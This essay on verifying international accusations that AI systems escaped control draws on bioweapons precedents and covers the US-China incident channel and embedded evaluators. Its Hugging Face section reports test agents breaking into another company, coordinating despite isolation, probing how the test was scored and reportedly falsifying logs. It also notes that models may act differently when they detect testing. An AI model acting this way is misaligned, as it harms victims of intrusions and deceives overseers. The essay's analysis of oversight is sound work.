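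None of this is conclusive. A lack of traces in C proves little, because the system may never have gone there. A's precautions can indicate whether A is sincere but not whether it is right, since a government that had made an honest mistake would also protect its hospitals. The most useful evidence would probably be the records of a company outside both countries, which neither A nor B could easily have produced or altered.

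C should check its own computers even if it thinks A is probably lying. It should be more cautious about supporting a shutdown, because a false charge would give A a lead over its rival. If the charge is true, though, C cannot wait for the kind of proof scientists eventually found in Sverdlovsk. It could ask B to suspend only the system A has named and to preserve the records until an outsider has examined them. An innocent laboratory would lose some days of work. But A could make a new charge every month, and the short pauses would add up.

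C could also ask A at the start what finding would lead it to withdraw the charge. An honest accuser should be able to name one, so if A cannot, it is probably not looking for evidence against its charge.

### The Hugging Face incident

Much of this story really happened, within one country, in July 2026. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

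METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, the records of what a computer system has done.

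If a foreign government had publicly accused OpenAI on 17 July, it would have been right, but American officials would probably have denied the charge in good faith, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its agents. If the same government had said in September that those agents were still loose, it would have been wrong, as far as anyone knows. An allegation about AI can go from true to false within days, so anyone checking one has to ask when the accuser thinks the loss of control began and whether it has ended.

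The incident would also be useful for propaganda. A hostile government could say, accurately, that hundreds of American AI agents had attacked a company together and tried to cover it up. It could then add that OpenAI was hiding a second, much worse escape. A journalist could confirm everything except the second escape, just as a reader of the *Patriot* letter could confirm Fort Detrick's history but not the claim about AIDS.

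According to VOA, Australia later made a milder charge, that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is an American ally with no leading AI company of its own to promote, so there was little reason to suspect its motives. If Beijing had made the same charge on the same evidence, many Americans would have dismissed it.

Washington makes such claims about China too. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Reuters, adds that people are reportedly using these models for cyberattacks. This is an accusation of misuse, not of lost control. It may well be true, but Bessent's conclusion suits his government, so his statement adds little to any evidence of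 particular attacks.

### How AI differs from germs

AI laboratories resemble biological ones in several ways that help a false accuser. Much of their work is secret, for commercial as well as military reasons. It is also dual-use, since a system that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them. An accuser can usually base a charge on something true, and no international inspectors have a right to visit the laboratories.

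The Biological Weapons Convention states what is forbidden, even if nobody can enforce it. No comparable treaty covers the loss of control of an AI system, so B could accept most of A's description and still say that it had broken no rule. Governments also have not agreed on what "lost control" means. If an agent got out of a test for ten minutes before an engineer stopped it, A might call that a loss of control and B might not.

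But AI developers have disclosed failures of their own systems much faster than governments have disclosed failures at their germ laboratories. Moscow took 13 years to acknowledge the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, while OpenAI named its own agents as the cause of an incident within weeks. OpenAI may have done so largely because the victim was another company that had already disclosed the incident. A military laboratory whose system had damaged only the laboratory's own computers would have much less reason to tell anyone.

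The best evidence about Sverdlovsk, such as the wind records, was outside the laboratory's control. But an AI incident leaves mostly computer records, which a company can alter, delete or withhold as trade secrets. If the report about the July agents is right, the system under suspicion can alter them too, so an honest laboratory could hand over false logs without knowing it. The remedy is to compare the logs with copies held by someone else, such as the victim or the company that carried the traffic. Those copies aren't kept forever, so an investigator who arrives after a year of diplomacy may find very little.

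Investigators can rerun an AI incident, unlike an epidemic. With access to the same model and a safe copy of the test, they could check whether the agents behave the same way. If they did, this would show that the accusation is plausible, but not that the event happened. Failure to reproduce the behavior would be even weaker evidence, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

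### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Many people distrust warnings that AI companies give about their own products. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors that the model is powerful. It may also benefit from strict rules if it can afford to follow them and its smaller competitors cannot. These are good reasons to give little weight to a general prediction of catastrophe from someone who runs an AI company. Even if the speaker sincerely believes the prediction, someone who didn't could make it just as easily.

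The argument works less well against a disclosure like OpenAI's. The company said that its agents had probably broken into somebody's computers, rather than that they might one day do so, and the victim could contradict it. Few customers would probably want an agent that attacks other businesses. John Strand, who owns a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that AI models "going rogue is an actual business risk". He was praising a different company's decision to admit evaluators, but the point applies here.

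OpenAI's disclosure was less voluntary than it looks, though. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in, and OpenAI may have expected someone to trace it eventually. Companies can also choose which failures to publish and how to describe them. We can therefore infer from a disclosure that at least one failure happened, but not how many others there were.

So the marketing objection is a reason to look for outside evidence, and there was some in July. Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI explained it, and METR investigated afterwards.

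### Whom have inspections and rebuttals persuaded?

Governments have tried several ways of answering allegations about biological and chemical weapons. In 2018 Georgia let experts and diplomats from 17 countries visit the Lugar Center, the American-funded laboratory outside Tbilisi that Russia had been accusing for years. Georgia and Germany reported the visit to the other BWC parties as a "peer review". According to Sundelson and colleagues, the visitors refuted or dismissed Russia's claims.

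Russia was not satisfied, and Zanders writes that Georgia's efforts at transparency became a target of Russian disinformation. China does not seem to have been reassured about American laboratories in general. In October 2021 the Russian and Chinese foreign ministers complained that the United States had more than 200 laboratories abroad that operated without transparency. Lentzos and Francese, an arms-control scholar and an Italian diplomat who helped run the 2022 Review Conference, describe the statement as part of the two countries' growing partnership on biosecurity.

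The Lugar visit was short and by invitation, so it could show what was in the rooms that day but could not rule out earlier work or work elsewhere. Still, the visitors could report what they had seen, which gave undecided governments better evidence than Georgia's word. Nobody appears to have measured how many of those governments the visit persuaded.

The UN Secretary-General can send investigators after an alleged chemical or biological attack. The best-known test of this mechanism was in Syria, where a UN team was already in Damascus to look into earlier reports when sarin hit Ghouta in August 2013. The team reached the area within a week, took samples and interviewed survivors. In September it reported clear and convincing evidence that rockets had carried sarin, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had fired them. After that, few people disputed the use of sarin, but Russia went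 on blaming the rebels.

The mechanism deals only with the use of weapons, so it would need a new mandate and different experts to investigate an AI system that had escaped from a laboratory. Many governments seem to value its independence. In 2020 Russia proposed updating the mechanism's rules, but Lentzos and Francese report that several states thought the changes would weaken it, and 63 voted against the draft in a UN committee. A second attempt failed in 2021.

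In 2015 the Security Council created a joint team from the UN and the OPCW that could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. After the team blamed the Assad government for several attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017. In 2018 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW itself that power. They could do so because they voted, while the parties to the BWC need consensus. The OPCW's inspectors persuaded most of those governments but never persuaded Russia.

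The OPCW's work on Syria's hidden weapons may be the most useful precedent for AI, because it shows that inspectors without full access can still tell other governments what they could not inspect. The OPCW's inspectors could not find the missing stock while Assad held power, but they correctly warned that his declaration was incomplete.

Prompt, detailed rebuttals have also had mixed results. After the American and Ukrainian replies at the 2022 BWC meeting, many Western countries supported the two delegations, while China kept questioning the American programmes. Lentzos and Francese add that many members of the Non-Aligned Movement were vague or said nothing. Some of those governments may have been undecided, and others may have been refusing to join a quarrel between great powers. The replies may have helped keep them from supporting Russia later, but their silence does not show that they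 believed the replies.

Russia had asked both countries for answers in mid-June and decided within two weeks that it had received nothing of substance. Zanders adds that Russia kept making new allegations, so the accused could never finish answering. The 2022 meeting might have dealt with this by appointing a small group to continue the work, as the 1997 meeting on Cuba's charge had done. The follow-up was removed from the final report at Russia's late request.

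In all these cases the accuser, or the guilty party's protector, kept its position. Inspections are still worthwhile because the people who can change their minds are mostly in countries like C, and an AI investigation should be designed for them. It would help if the accuser had to put the whole charge in writing before anyone answered it, and if investigators could publish their findings without A's or B's consent.

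### A line between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the governments did not say when the channel would open, what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal.

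Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a call would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably hire technical staff to do it. The July attack shows why company reporting has to come first, since Washington could not have warned anyone about OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew what they had done.

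Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks. The affected country may not be able to tell the two apart, but it is less likely to mistake an intrusion for an act of war if the other country quickly admits that one of its systems has escaped.

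Such an embarrassing admission would also be easier to believe than an accusation, so the channel is likely to be more useful for reporting the escape of one's own system than for alleging the escape of another government's. A could still use it to warn B privately before making an accusation in public. If A skipped a working channel and began with a press conference, C would have some reason to think that A wanted publicity. This would not be proof, because A might have feared that B would use the time to destroy evidence.

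The channel has no one to judge whether a warning is true, and it does not include C. Governments also do not always use the forums they have. In April 2021 the US State Department explicitly said for the first time that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the BWC, but Lentzos and Francese note that the United States did not formally raise the matter under the treaty.

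The channel does not seem to be working yet. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before Trump's trip to Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the talks were meant to set up a direct line for serious incidents, among other goals. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public statement of who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. The leaders met two days later. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, which would have been the first chance to settle these details.

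After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. If either country later accuses the other of breaking the promise, a third state will have no text to judge the accusation against. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If they agreed on such duties, an accuser could at least allege a specific breach.

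International AI inspectors are a more distant prospect. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for the more modest aim of having the two governments talk regularly before a crisis.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic began first. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive access much like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

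Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove passages in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

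That right to complain matters because it lets METR tell outsiders that an account is incomplete, as the OPCW did with Syria. In the hypothetical case, C could draw quite different conclusions from a short statement that the evaluators had seen the relevant records than from a statement that the laboratory had refused to show them.

Evaluators working inside an AI company can also catch problems that a test of the finished product would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and hoped to do this embedded work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the attack did happen while OpenAI was still testing the agents, so an inspection at release would have come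 too late to prevent it.

Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners. He calls the arrangement a pilot. Six people could probably do more if an accusation named a particular system and date, because they would know which records to look at first.

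OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access.

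The evaluators have got further than the US-China channel, since METR, at least, has started work. By the end of November it had been inside Anthropic for about six weeks under the new terms, too short a time to judge whether it can find something the company would rather hide. The arrangement is also voluntary, and it won't be properly tested until the evaluators want to publish something that hurts the company.

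It is harder to say whether anyone abroad would believe them. If China accused an American laboratory of losing control of a system and METR said the laboratory had not, Chinese officials could reply that METR is an American organisation working there with the company's permission. Russia said much the same about the visitors to Tbilisi. Governments with less at stake might listen to METR, especially if it had criticised the company before. None of these agreements covers a laboratory in China, so if the United States accused one, C would have little more to go on than what the two governments said and any traces it could find on its own computers.
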